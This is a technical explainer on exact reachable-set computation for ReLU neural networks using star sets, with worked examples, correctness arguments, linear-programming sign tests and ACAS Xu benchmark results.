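# Exact computation of a ReLU layer on star sets by splitting neuron by neuron

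## ReLU layers, reachable sets and stars

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network's outputs stay within stated limits for every input in a given infinite set. In many networks the only nonlinear operation is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. For these networks, a computer can decide the question exactly, apart from rounding errors, by computing the set of all outputs the network can produce. One efficient way to store that set is as a collection of star sets, or stars. A star represents a polytope (a bounded convex region with flat faces) in a form that takes little computation to pass through a layer's arithmetic.

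### Layers and reachable sets

A fully connected ReLU layer takes a vector z, multiplies it by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b and applies the ReLU to every entry of the result:

y = max(0, Wz + b).

Entry x_i of the vector x = Wz + b is the pre-activation value of neuron i, and the neuron outputs y_i = max(0, x_i). A network chains several such layers, and the last one often omits the ReLU. For a given set of inputs, the reachable set of the network is the set of all outputs those inputs produce.

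Tran, Musau and colleagues, in *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, work through a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, three hidden neurons and two outputs. The hidden neurons have the pre-activation values

x₁ = 2z₁ + 0.5, x₂ = z₁ − z₂ − 1, x₃ = z₁ + z₂ − 0.5,

and the two outputs are max(0, −y₁ + y₃ − 0.5) and max(0, y₁ − y₂ + 0.5). The input (1, 1) gives the pre-activation values (2.5, −1, 1.5), hence the hidden outputs (2.5, 0, 1.5), hence the network output (0, 3).

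Now let both inputs vary between 0 and 2. The first output then takes exactly the values from 0 to 0.5, and the second exactly those from 1 to 5. (The paper prints 1 to 2 for the second output, which must be a mistake, since the input (1, 1) gives 3.) A quicker calculation bounds each hidden output separately, which gives 0.5 to 4.5, 0 to 1 and 0 to 3.5, and then treats the three as independent. This gives 0 to 2.5 for the first output and 0 to 5 for the second. The interval for the first output is five times as long as the exact one because the calculation pairs the smallest y₁ with the largest y₃. No single input produces both, since y₁ is smallest at z₁ = 0, where y₃ cannot exceed 1.5.

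Suppose that the first output must never exceed 1. The exact reachable set proves that the network meets this requirement, but the quick calculation does not, since its interval extends past 1. Any set that contains the reachable set is an over-approximation of it. An over-approximation can prove that a limit holds, because it includes every output the network can reach, but it cannot prove that a limit is broken, because the points past the limit may be ones that the network never reaches.

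*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, gives the standard vocabulary for this difference. A method is sound if a property holds whenever the method reports that it holds. It is complete if it never answers "unknown" and never reports a violation where there is none. Over-approximation keeps soundness and usually gives up completeness, while exact analysis is both sound and complete. But *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly, and few people expect one to exist.

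### From polyhedra to stars

An exact reachable set need not be convex. For example, applying the ReLU to each coordinate of the points on the segment from (−1, 1) to (1, −1) gives an L-shaped line from (0, 1) to the origin to (1, 0), which does not contain (0.5, 0.5), the midpoint between its ends. But the set is always a union of convex pieces. Each piece comes from fixing, for every neuron, whether its pre-activation value is positive. Each of these conditions is a linear inequality on the layer's input, so the inputs that satisfy all of them form a polytope. On that polytope the layer acts as an affine map (a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a fixed vector) that outputs zero for each neuron on the negative side, and the affine image of a polytope is a polytope. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017) turned this into an algorithm in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification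 for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*. They showed that if the input set is a union of polytopes, the output of every layer is too, so the computation can continue layer by layer. For a randomly generated network with three inputs and seven hidden layers of seven neurons, the reachable set was a union of 1,250 polytopes.

In 2019 Tran and colleagues replaced the enumeration of sign choices with a pass through the layer one neuron at a time, but they still stored each piece as a list of linear inequalities on its coordinates. In that form the affine map is the slow step. Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020) explain in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* that it requires converting between a polytope's inequalities and its corners, and a box in 50 dimensions needs 100 inequalities but has more than 10¹⁵ corners. Later in 2019, in *Star-Based Reachability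 Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues kept the neuron-by-neuron pass but stored the pieces as stars. They took the star from *Simulation-Equivalent Reachability of Large Linear Systems with Inputs*, where Bak and Duggirala (2017) used it to follow sets of states through linear control systems with up to 10,914 dimensions. With stars the affine map is only a matrix product, and Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues measured an average speed-up of more than 70 times over the polyhedron method.

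### What a star is, and two things to do with it

A star is the set of points

{ c + Vα : Cα ≤ d }.

Here c is a vector with n entries, called the centre, and V is a matrix with n rows and m columns, called the basis matrix. The m entries of α are the predicate variables, and the linear constraints Cα ≤ d are the predicate. The predicate defines a polytope in the m-dimensional space of α, and V and c map it into the n-dimensional space of the neurons, possibly stretching, tilting or flattening it. The star is empty exactly when no α satisfies the predicate.

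Any polytope can be written as a star with the origin as centre, the identity matrix as basis, and the polytope's own inequalities as the predicate, with α in place of the coordinates. This representation is not unique, and another is sometimes more convenient. For example, the input square of the small network is the star with centre (1, 1), the identity as basis, and the predicate −1 ≤ α₁ ≤ 1, −1 ≤ α₂ ≤ 1.

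The first operation is the affine map. A point c + Vα goes to

W(c + Vα) + b = (Wc + b) + (WV)α,

so the image is a star with centre Wc + b and basis matrix WV, and its predicate is the old one, untouched. In the example the hidden layer's weights and bias turn the input square into a star with centre (2.5, −1, 1.5) and a basis matrix with the rows (2, 0), (1, −1) and (1, 1). This is a flat parallelogram floating in three-dimensional space, and the four inequalities on α still describe it completely. For a layer that maps 50 neurons to 50 neurons, with five predicate variables, the whole operation costs about 15,000 multiplications, however many constraints the predicate has gathered by then.

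The second operation is the intersection with a half-space, the set of points x with h·x ≤ g for some row vector h and number g. Substituting x = c + Vα gives

(hV)α ≤ g − h·c.

That is a single linear constraint on α, so the intersection is the same star with one more row in C and one more entry in d. The centre and basis matrix don't change. In the parallelogram, the second rows of the centre and basis matrix give x₂ = −1 + α₁ − α₂, so keeping only the part where x₂ ≥ 0 adds the constraint −α₁ + α₂ ≤ −1. This reduces the square of permitted α to the triangle with corners (0, −1), (1, −1) and (1, 0).

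The exact method uses these two operations. Intersection with a half-space cuts a star where a neuron's pre-activation value changes sign, and the affine map applies the weights and sets coordinates to zero. Neither operation changes what α stands for. Because the input set was itself a star in α, a constraint added in the sixth layer is still a constraint on the network's input. The triangle above corresponds to the inputs with corners (1, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 1), all of which have x₂ ≥ 0. If some piece of the reachable set violates a safety limit, the same substitution gives all the inputs responsible, which an over-approximating method generally cannot do.

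### Linear programs, zonotopes and stable neurons

Deciding where to cut a star requires the range of each neuron, meaning the smallest and largest pre-activation values it takes over the star. For a general star, finding this range requires linear programming. A linear program (LP) minimises or maximises a linear function under linear constraints, and standard solvers handle it efficiently. The largest value of x_i over a star is c_i plus the maximum of V_i α subject to Cα ≤ d, where V_i is row i of the basis matrix. On the triangle, for example, maximising 1.5 + α₁ + α₂ gives 2.5, at α = (1, 0), and minimising it gives 0.5, at α = (0, −1).

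When the predicate is just the box −1 ≤ α_j ≤ 1, the set is a zonotope, an affine image of a box, and the range of each x_i can be found without a solver. Each α_j can be set independently to the end of its interval that minimizes or maximizes x_i, so x_i ranges from c_i − Σ_j|V_ij| to c_i + Σ_j|V_ij|. Over the uncut parallelogram, x₃ has the range 1.5 ± (1 + 1), or −0.5 to 3.5.

Zonotopes go through affine maps as easily as stars do, and computing their ranges takes far less work. They cannot replace stars in an exact computation because they are symmetric about their centre. The triangle lacks this symmetry, and an arbitrary cut through a zonotope generally destroys it.

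A neuron is stable over a given star if its range lies on one side of zero, and unstable if the range contains both negative and positive values. In the example, x₁ has the range 0.5 to 4.5 and is stable, while x₂ has the range −3 to 1 and is unstable. (The documentation of the NNV toolbox, VeriVITAL's *Star Set Reachability*, uses the word "crossing" for unstable neurons.) A stable neuron takes almost no computation once its range is known. If the range is positive, the ReLU changes nothing, and if it is negative, one affine map sets the neuron's output to zero over the whole star. The method has to split the star only for unstable neurons.

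Whether a neuron is stable depends on the star. The third neuron is unstable over the whole input square, where it ranges from −0.5 to 3.5. On the triangle where x₂ ≥ 0, the two LPs above give a range of 0.5 to 2.5, so it is stable there. Splitting at one neuron can therefore make a split at another unnecessary, which is one reason the number of pieces in practice stays below the number of sign combinations.

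### ACAS Xu, the standard test set

Nearly every paper on the exact star method reports results on the ACAS Xu networks. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues horizontal turn advisories. According to Bak and colleagues, its design process produced a 2 GB lookup table, which 45 neural networks compress to 3 MB. The compression is not exact, so the networks themselves have to be checked even if the table's behaviour is acceptable.

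Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons (300 in all) and five outputs. The inputs are the distance and angle to the other aircraft (the intruder), its heading relative to the system's own aircraft, and the speeds of both aircraft. Two other quantities, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, take only discrete values and determine which of the 45 networks applies. The outputs are scores for the five possible advisories, which *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) lists as clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

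Katz and colleagues introduced these networks as a test set for verification, together with ten properties that they ought to satisfy. Property 3 states that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score when an intruder is directly ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, and flying towards the aircraft. Property 4 states the same for an intruder that is directly ahead but flying away at a lower speed. Both properties suit the star method. The permitted inputs form a box, hence a star with at most five predicate variables, and the number of variables stays the same through all six layers. A property is violated if "clear of conflict" scores no higher than any of the other four advisories, which can be written as four linear inequalities on the outputs. To check one star of the reachable set, the method adds these inequalities to the star's predicate and uses an LP solver to determine whether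 any α satisfies the combined constraints.

Katz and colleagues initially tested the first four properties on only some of the networks and later on all 45, for a total of 180 test cases. Bak and colleagues used all 180 in their experiments.

*NNV*, the paper that presents the toolbox, compares exact and over-approximate methods on property 3 for all 45 networks in the test set. The exact star method reached a verdict for every network. An approximate star method, which avoids cutting by enclosing the true output of each layer in one larger star, left 16 networks undecided, and a method that uses only zonotopes left 43.

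## Splitting a star at one neuron

The affine map produces a star of pre-activation values with centre c, basis matrix V and predicate Cα ≤ d. The exact method then applies the ReLU to one coordinate of this star at a time, until it has covered every neuron in the layer. Tran and colleagues call the operation for a single neuron stepReLU in their 2019 paper on stars.

### The step at neuron i

The pre-activation value of neuron i is

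x_i = c_i + V_i α,

where V_i is row i of the basis matrix. What the method does next depends on the neuron's range over the star.

A stable positive neuron leaves the star unchanged. For a stable negative neuron, the method sets c_i and all entries of V_i to zero, so that coordinate i is zero for every α. Tran and colleagues write this as multiplication by a matrix M, the identity matrix with column i set to zero, so that the new star has centre Mc and basis matrix MV. For 50 neurons and five predicate variables, computing these two products takes as much arithmetic as the layer's affine map, but a program can get the same result by setting six numbers to zero.

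Neither of these cases touches the predicate. An unstable neuron does change it, because the ReLU now follows one rule on part of the star and another rule on the rest. The method makes two copies of the star and intersects one with the half-space x_i ≥ 0 and the other with x_i ≤ 0, which adds one constraint to each:

- The positive piece gets −V_i α ≤ c_i. Its centre and basis matrix stay as they were.
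- The negative piece gets V_i α ≤ −c_i, and then the method sets c_i and V_i to zero.

For the negative piece, the constraint has to be added before the zeroing, because zeroing erases the numbers used to build the constraint. The pseudocode of Bak and colleagues follows this order.

The second hidden neuron of the small network in the previous section is an example of a split, since x₂ = −1 + α₁ − α₂ ranges from −3 to 1. The positive piece is the triangle cut out in that section. The negative piece has the extra constraint α₁ − α₂ ≤ 1, the centre (2.5, 0, 1.5) and the basis rows (2, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The input (1, 1) corresponds to α = (0, 0), which satisfies this constraint. At that α, the negative piece gives the point (2.5, 0, 1.5), which matches the hidden output calculated directly.

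### Why the two pieces are exact

We claim that the two pieces together contain exactly the points that the ReLU at neuron i produces from the star. Let Θ be the star before the step, and let r_i be the function that replaces coordinate x_i of a vector x with max(0, x_i) and leaves the other coordinates unchanged.

The two pieces together contain r_i(x) for every point x = c + Vα of Θ. If x_i ≥ 0, then α satisfies −V_i α ≤ c_i in addition to the old predicate, so x lies in the positive piece, and r_i(x) = x. If x_i ≤ 0, then α satisfies the predicate of the negative piece, and the point of that piece at α is x with coordinate i set to zero, which is r_i(x).

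Conversely, each point of the positive piece comes from an α that satisfies the new predicate. The step only added a constraint, so this α also satisfies the old predicate. The point therefore lies in Θ and has x_i ≥ 0, so r_i maps it to itself. Each point of the negative piece comes from an α for which x = c + Vα lies in Θ and has x_i ≤ 0. Setting coordinate i of x to zero gives the point, which is r_i(x). Both pieces are therefore contained in r_i(Θ).

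The argument proves that the two sets are equal and also that, for every permitted α, the new star's point at α is the ReLU of the old star's point at α. Every later step preserves this link between α and the output, and the method needs it to find the unsafe inputs.

The approximate method of Tran and colleagues avoids splitting the star by introducing a new predicate variable for the neuron's output y_i, with the constraints y_i ≥ 0, y_i ≥ x_i and y_i ≤ u(x_i − l)/(u − l), where l and u are the ends of the neuron's range. For the neuron with the range −3 to 1, these constraints allow any output between 0 and 0.75 at x₂ = 0, where the ReLU gives exactly 0. This gives one star instead of two, but the predicate has an extra variable, and the original α no longer determines the output.

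### Points on the cut

Both constraints include x_i = 0, so the two pieces share the star's points on the cut. Tran and colleagues define the negative piece in their text by the strict condition x_i < 0, but in their worked example they use x_i ≤ 0, as do Bak and colleagues. A predicate of the form Cα ≤ d cannot express strict inequalities, and the method does not need them. At x_i = 0, the rule for the positive piece leaves the value at 0 and the rule for the negative piece sets it to 0, so the shared points have the same correct outputs in both pieces.

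The outputs of the two pieces can overlap much more than that. In the worked example of Tran and colleagues, the star is the square of points (x₁, x₂) with both coordinates between −1 and 1, and the step acts on x₁. The right half of the square is unchanged, and the left half collapses onto the segment from (0, −1) to (0, 1), an edge of the right half. If only the set of outputs mattered, a program could delete the negative piece. But that piece contains half of the inputs, and without it the program could not list all the inputs that lead to a given output.

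### A whole layer, in any order

The ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so applying it to a vector is the same as applying r₁, then r₂, and so on up to r_n. A layer of n neurons therefore takes n steps, each applied to every star left by the previous step. *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes the same procedure geometrically: the hyperplanes x_k = 0 cut the set one after another, a projection flattens the parts on the negative side, and the recursion considers only neurons whose hyperplane intersects the set.

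The order in which the method processes the neurons does not affect the result. The step at neuron i changes only coordinate i, so when the method reaches neuron j, c_j and V_j are still the values that the affine map produced, and the constraint for neuron j is the same in any order. The predicate of a final piece holds for exactly those α that satisfy the old predicate, give x_i ≥ 0 for each neuron with a plus in the piece's activation pattern, and give x_i ≤ 0 for each neuron with a minus. Changing the order only rearranges these conditions. Zeroing one row leaves the others unchanged, so the centre and basis matrix also come out the same.

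The method adds no constraint for a stable neuron. If neuron j is positive over a whole piece, every α in the piece already satisfies −V_j α ≤ c_j, so adding this constraint would only lengthen the list. The same neuron may be unstable on another piece, or might have been unstable if the method had processed it earlier, and then the list contains the constraint. Different processing orders can therefore produce different lists of constraints for the same piece, but the set of permitted α is the same.

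Some activation patterns may occur only on a boundary. Suppose that x₁ = α₁, x₂ = α₂ and x₃ = α₁ + α₂, with both predicate variables between −1 and 1. The pattern (+, +, −) then permits only the point α = (0, 0), where all three values are zero. If the method splits only neurons whose range contains both negative and positive values, this one-point piece never appears, because x₃ ranges from 0 to 2 over the piece with x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0. The point still belongs to the piece (+, +, +). In general, if the permitted α fill a region with an interior, a cut with points strictly on both sides leaves two regions that also have interiors. By induction every final piece has an interior, where each neuron is strictly positive, strictly negative, or zero over the whole star. The final pieces are therefore those whose patterns some α produces with strict signs (apart from neurons that are always zero),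 so they don't depend on the order of the steps.

Xiang and colleagues used an equivalent method for polyhedra that goes through all 2ⁿ activation patterns. For each pattern, they formed a diagonal matrix P with a 1 for every positive neuron and a 0 for every other, restricted the set to the points with (I − P)x ≤ 0 and Px ≥ 0, and took y = Px as the output. (The printed formula in their theorem for unions of polyhedra omits the final multiplication by P, so it describes the piece before the ReLU, with its negative coordinates still in place.) Liu and colleagues describe the version for stars, again with one subset for each pattern. P is the product of the matrices M of the negative neurons, so both methods give the same pieces. But splitting neuron by neuron extends only the partial patterns that some α realises, so it does not have to try all 2ⁿ.

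Splitting neuron by neuron also keeps the predicate small. No step adds a predicate variable, because the output on each piece is a linear function of the existing α. A split adds one constraint to each of its two pieces, and a stable neuron adds none. If the input star has p constraints, then after N neurons no star has more than p + N. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons and its input box has ten constraints, so each star has at most 310 constraints on five variables.

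### Four neurons worked through

Let both inputs vary between −1 and 1, and let the layer have four neurons with the weight rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0.5, −0.5) and the bias (0, 0, −0.5, 2). With α equal to the input, the star of pre-activation values has the centre (0, 0, −0.5, 2), the four weight rows as its basis matrix, and the four inequalities of the box as its predicate. The pre-activation values are

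x₁ = α₁, x₂ = α₂, x₃ = −0.5 + α₁ + α₂, x₄ = 2 + 0.5α₁ − 0.5α₂.

Over the whole box, x₁ and x₂ range from −1 to 1, x₃ ranges from −2.5 to 1.5, and x₄ ranges from 1 to 3. Neuron 4 is stable and positive, and the other three are unstable.

The step at neuron 1 cuts the box along α₁ = 0, and the step at neuron 2 cuts both halves along α₂ = 0. There are now four stars, and each has a unit square of permitted α. What happens at neuron 3 depends on the square:

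- Where α₁ and α₂ are both at least 0, x₃ ranges from −0.5 to 1.5, so the method splits.
- Where α₁ ≥ 0 and α₂ ≤ 0, x₃ ranges from −1.5 to 0.5, so the method splits.
- Where α₁ ≤ 0 and α₂ ≥ 0, the range is again −1.5 to 0.5, so the method splits.
- Where both are at most 0, x₃ ranges from −2.5 to −0.5. Neuron 3 is stable and negative, and the method only zeroes its row.

Neuron 4 changes nothing, so the layer outputs seven stars. The eighth combination of signs for the first three neurons, (−, −, +), is impossible because it would require two nonpositive numbers to add up to at least 0.5. The table lists the seven pieces, all of which have y₄ = 2 + 0.5α₁ − 0.5α₂.

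| Signs of x₁, x₂, x₃ | Corners of the region of permitted α | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +, +, + | (0.5, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), (0, 0.5) | α₁ | α₂ | −0.5 + α₁ + α₂ |
| +, +, − | (0, 0), (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) | α₁ | α₂ | 0 |
| +, −, + | (0.5, 0), (1, 0), (1, −0.5) | α₁ | 0 | −0.5 + α₁ + α₂ |
| +, −, − | (0, 0), (0.5, 0), (1, −0.5), (1, −1), (0, −1) | α₁ | 0 | 0 |
| −, +, + | (0, 0.5), (0, 1), (−0.5, 1) | 0 | α₂ | −0.5 + α₁ + α₂ |
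| −, +, − | (0, 0), (0, 0.5), (−0.5, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, 0) | 0 | α₂ | 0 |
| −, −, − | (0, 0), (−1, 0), (−1, −1), (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A program doesn't store corners. For the pattern (+, +, +) it stores the original centre and basis matrix, the four box inequalities and three more constraints:

−α₁ ≤ 0, −α₂ ≤ 0, −α₁ − α₂ ≤ −0.5.

For (+, −, +) it stores the centre (0, 0, −0.5, 2), the basis rows (1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0.5, −0.5), and the added constraints −α₁ ≤ 0, α₂ ≤ 0 and −α₁ − α₂ ≤ −0.5. The zero row belongs to neuron 2.

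For (−, −, −) the centre is (0, 0, 0, 2), and the basis rows are (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0) and (0.5, −0.5). The only added constraints are α₁ ≤ 0 and α₂ ≤ 0, because neuron 3 was stable. The permitted α still fill a square, but the outputs lie on the line segment from (0, 0, 0, 1.5) to (0, 0, 0, 2.5). For instance, every input with α₁ = α₂ in this square gives the output (0, 0, 0, 2). A star can represent such a flattened set without special treatment, because its definition does not require the basis matrix to preserve dimension.

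Neighbouring pieces give the same output where they meet. For example, the point α = (0, 0) belongs to the four pieces (+, +, −), (+, −, −), (−, +, −) and (−, −, −), and all four give the output (0, 0, 0, 2).

Processing the neurons in the order 3, 1, 2 gives the same seven regions as in the table. The steps at neurons 3 and 1 leave four stars. One of them has x₃ ≥ 0 and x₁ ≤ 0, that is, α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0.5 and α₁ ≤ 0. These conditions force α₂ ≥ 0.5, so neuron 2 is stable there and the impossible pattern (−, −, +) again does not appear. The other three stars split at neuron 2, which makes seven in total. The star for (−, +, +) now has two added constraints instead of the three it had in the original order, and the star for (−, −, −) has three instead of two.

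Both calculations recompute each neuron's range for every star. The 2019 algorithm by Tran and colleagues computes the ranges only once per layer, before any split. It would therefore also cut the (−, −) square at neuron 3 and produce an eighth star with an empty predicate. The method can detect and drop this star by solving another linear program.

### Reading off the unsafe inputs

The constraints of an output star still apply to the input, so the method can find the inputs that lead to a forbidden output by adding only the condition that the output is forbidden.

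Suppose that, in the four-neuron example, an output is unsafe if y₃ ≥ 0.25. On the three pieces where neuron 3 is positive, substituting the formula for y₃ gives −α₁ − α₂ ≤ −0.75. On the other four pieces row 3 of the basis matrix is zero, so the same substitution gives 0 ≤ −0.25, which no α satisfies. Three regions of unsafe inputs remain:

- for (+, −, +), the triangle with corners (0.75, 0), (1, 0) and (1, −0.25);
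- for (−, +, +), the triangle with corners (0, 0.75), (0, 1) and (−0.25, 1);
- for (+, +, +), the part of the unit square where α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0.75.

Together they make up the triangle with corners (−0.25, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −0.25), which contains exactly the inputs in the box with y₃ ≥ 0.25. Three of the seven stars reach the unsafe outputs, but the triangle covers only about a fifth of the box, so the number of unsafe stars is a poor measure of how common unsafe inputs are.

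Theorem 2 of the 2019 paper gives the general rule. Let the input star have centre c and basis matrix V, and let the output stars have predicates P₁, …, P_k. Intersecting the j-th output star with the unsafe region adds constraints to P_j, giving a new predicate P̄_j. The network is safe if and only if every P̄_j is empty. Otherwise, the complete set of unsafe inputs is the union of the stars with centre c, basis matrix V and predicate P̄_j, over all j for which P̄_j is not empty.

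The proof uses the same α to describe an input and its output. Every input in the set has some α that satisfies the input star's predicate. This α lies in at least one final piece, and the output star of that piece maps α to the network's output for that input. The input is therefore unsafe if and only if its α also satisfies the added constraints. The same argument works for a network with many layers, since the affine map of the next layer changes only the centre and basis matrix.

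Storing the outputs as inequalities on their own coordinates would lose their connection to the inputs. In the four-neuron example, it would leave only the segment from (0, 0, 0, 1.5) to (0, 0, 0, 2.5) for the (−, −) square, with no record of which inputs produced it.

Tran and colleagues tested this on ACAS Xu network 2-8, using the input set of property 4 (property 3 in their numbering). The network satisfies that property, so they made up another that it violates, in which an output is unsafe if the score for "clear of conflict" is at least 15.8 and the score for "strong right" is at most 15.09. The reachable set consisted of 421 stars, 60 of which reached the unsafe region. Building the complete set of unsafe inputs, a union of 60 stars, took 0.99 seconds, not counting the time to compute the 421 stars.

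They note that random simulation can efficiently find a single unsafe input, so the advantage of the exact method here is that it finds all of them. They suggest using the complete set as a source of adversarial inputs for training. To find the complete set, the method has to compute every star. A program that only checks whether the network is safe can stop at the first unsafe star, as the one by Bak and colleagues does.

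The theorem is simplest to apply when the unsafe region is convex, as in the experiment on network 2-8, where an output is unsafe if it satisfies two inequalities at once. Tran and colleagues state the theorem for a safe region given by several linear constraints. An output is then unsafe if it violates any of them, so the unsafe region is a union of half-spaces, and a single output star can contribute several sets of unsafe inputs, one for each constraint. This requires solving more linear programs, but the full set of unsafe inputs is still complete.

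### Other piecewise linear functions

The same step works for any activation function made of linear pieces. The method cuts the star wherever the formula changes and applies each piece's formula to c_i and V_i. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification*, write this out for four functions. The leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a constant γ between 0 and 1, so the negative piece gets γc_i and γV_i instead of zeros. The hard tanh replaces any number below a lower limit or above an upper limit with that limit. It can therefore produce three pieces, and on the two outer ones the method zeroes V_i and sets c_i to the limit. The hard sigmoid works the same way with the outer values 0 and 1, and its middle piece needs a scaling and a shift. The method also works for max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block of an image. Tran, Bak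 and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, cut the set according to which pixel is the largest. In their example, two pixels have the values 4 + α and 3, and α varies between −2 and 2, so the cut falls at α = −1. All these functions are continuous, so neighbouring pieces agree on the cut, just as they do for the ReLU. The unit step function, the fourth one that Antal and colleagues treat, jumps from a lower value to an upper one at a threshold, where it takes the upper value. They define the lower piece by a strict inequality, but a predicate with only ≤ constraints also includes the threshold in the lower piece and assigns the lower value there. The computed set can then contain limit points that the network approaches but never reaches. If the unsafe region touches the set only at such points, the method reports a violation that does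 not exist.

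## Finding ranges with linear programs and dropping empty pieces

At neuron i, the method must determine which signs x_i can take over the current star, and after the first splits this requires solving LPs. The number of LPs depends on how the method checks the signs and whether it repeats the check after each split.

### The sign test

Two LPs over the predicate variables give the two ends of neuron i's range:

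l_i = c_i + min { V_i α : Cα ≤ d } and u_i = c_i + max { V_i α : Cα ≤ d }.

The method splits the star only if l_i < 0 < u_i. The solver returns the minimising or maximising α as well as the value. This α stands for a concrete input, and running the network on that input would give neuron i exactly the extreme pre-activation value. A negative minimum therefore comes with an example that proves it. (Solvers compute with rounded numbers, so an end very close to zero needs separate care.)

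### Three versions of the test

The method needs only the possible signs of x_i, not the exact ends of its range. Bak and colleagues compared three ways of finding the signs, which they call Copy, Bounds and Sim.

Copy makes two copies of the star, adds x_i ≥ 0 to one and x_i ≤ 0 to the other, and uses an LP solver to check whether each copy is nonempty. A copy is nonempty exactly when some input gives the neuron a value of that sign or zero. If only one copy is nonempty, the neuron is stable. If both are, the neuron can take both signs, except when the star only touches the cut, as in the previous section's example with x₃ = α₁ + α₂. In that example, Copy followed literally would split off the one-point piece, which keeps the result exact but adds an unnecessary star.

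The bounds method solves two LPs to find l_i and u_i, the minimum and maximum of x_i over the star. This shows which copies are empty, as a feasibility test on each copy would, because the copy with x_i ≤ 0 has a point exactly when l_i ≤ 0, and the copy with x_i ≥ 0 has one exactly when u_i ≥ 0. The bounds also distinguish a range that ends at zero from one that crosses it. An LP solver does more work to find an optimum than to find any feasible point, but the bounds method does not have to copy the star or change its constraints.

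Sim, short for simulation, keeps one concrete point of the star with it, the stored point. The sign of the neuron's value at this point shows which end of the range to compute:

- If the stored point has x_i > 0, the program computes only the minimum. A minimum of at least 0 makes the neuron stable. A negative minimum means that the neuron takes both signs, since the stored point already has a positive value.
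- If the stored point has x_i < 0, the program computes only the maximum, and the same argument applies with the signs reversed.
- If the stored point has x_i = 0, it gives no information about the sign, and the program computes both ends.

This is correct as long as the stored point is in the star, because then its value of x_i lies between l_i and u_i. Every operation on the star must therefore update the point too. Bak and colleagues start with the centre of the input box, or with a point found by an LP if the input set is not a box, and apply each affine map and each zeroing to the point as well as to the star. At a split, the old stored point lies on one side of the cut and the optimal point of the LP lies on the other, so each piece already has a point. A program could store α instead of x, since c + Vα always gives the current point.

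The four-neuron example from the previous section shows the saving. The centre of the box is α = (0, 0), where x₁ = 0, so neuron 1 needs two LPs. Suppose the solver returns the corners (1, 1) and (−1, 1) as the points with the largest and smallest x₁. The right half of the box then stores (1, 1) and the left half (−1, 1). Both points have x₂ = 1, so neuron 2 needs one LP on each half. These LPs return, say, (1, −1) and (−1, −1), so each of the four squares has a stored point at its outer corner. Neuron 3 needs one LP on each square. Three of these LPs find a value of the opposite sign and cause a split. On the (−, −) square, the maximum is −0.5, so the neuron is stable there. Neuron 4 is positive at all seven stored points, so it needs one LP for its minimum on each of the seven pieces. The total is 2 + 2 + 4 + 7 = 15. It would be 14 if the starting point were off the first cut.

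Bak and colleagues timed all three versions on the ACAS Xu networks with a limit of ten minutes per case. The table lists the number of cases that finished and some of the run times in seconds.

| Case | Copy | Bounds | Sim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property 3, network 1-1 | 526 | 232 | 116 |
| Property 3, network 3-2 | 537 | 226 | 117 |
| Property 4, network 1-1 | 150 | 72 | 34 |
| Property 1, network 1-1 | over 600 | 399 | 166 |
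| Cases finished, out of 180 | 124 | 131 | 147 |

On property 3 and network 1-1, Bounds is 2.3 times as fast as Copy, and Sim is twice as fast as Bounds. The factor of two is consistent with the number of LPs, since the stored point replaces two LPs with one. On property 1 and network 1-1, Sim is 2.4 times as fast as Bounds, which is more than halving the number of LPs would explain. The LPs that Sim skips may take longer than the ones it solves, but the paper does not measure this.

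The stored point also has a precedent outside neural network verification. In *A new algorithm for enumeration of cells of hyperplane arrangements* (2016), Rada and Černý use one to list all the regions (cells) into which a set of hyperplanes divides a space. Their algorithm adds one hyperplane at a time and keeps a "witness" point for each cell. The witness shows that one side of the new hyperplane meets the cell, and one LP decides whether the other side does too. In the notation used here, the LP for the negative side would be

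maximise ε subject to Cα + ε ≤ d (in every row), V_i α + ε ≤ −c_i and ε ≤ 1.

If the largest ε is positive, the α that the solver returns satisfies every constraint strictly, so it lies in the interior of the new piece. If the largest ε is zero or negative, the piece is flat or empty and the algorithm does not create it. Sim uses a simpler LP, but its stored points usually lie at corners, so a later cut can pass exactly through one of them and make a second LP necessary. An interior point avoids the second LP because any cut through it must also pass through the interior of the piece, which means the neuron is unstable.

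### How empty pieces arise

As the previous section mentioned, the 2019 algorithm by Tran and colleagues computes the ranges of a layer only once, before any split. It then goes through the neurons whose range has a negative lower end and uses the same ranges for every piece, however many splits have happened in between. (The printed pseudocode passes the ranges of neurons 1, 2, 3 and so on to the step, where it should pass those of the neurons on its list. This is evidently a slip.)

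A range computed over the whole star is still a valid enclosure on each piece, since each piece is a subset of that star. A neuron that is stable over the star is also stable on each piece, so the algorithm never misses a split. But a neuron that is unstable over the star may be stable on some pieces, and the algorithm still cuts those pieces.

In the four-neuron example, the algorithm solves eight LPs and then cuts every star at each of the three unstable neurons. The empty star among the 2³ = 8 results is the one with the pattern (−, −, +). Its predicate consists of the four box inequalities and

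α₁ ≤ 0, α₂ ≤ 0, −α₁ − α₂ ≤ −0.5.

Adding these three inequalities gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −0.5. An LP solver can detect any empty star, because whenever a system Cα ≤ d has no solution, adding its rows with some choice of nonnegative weights gives such a contradiction.

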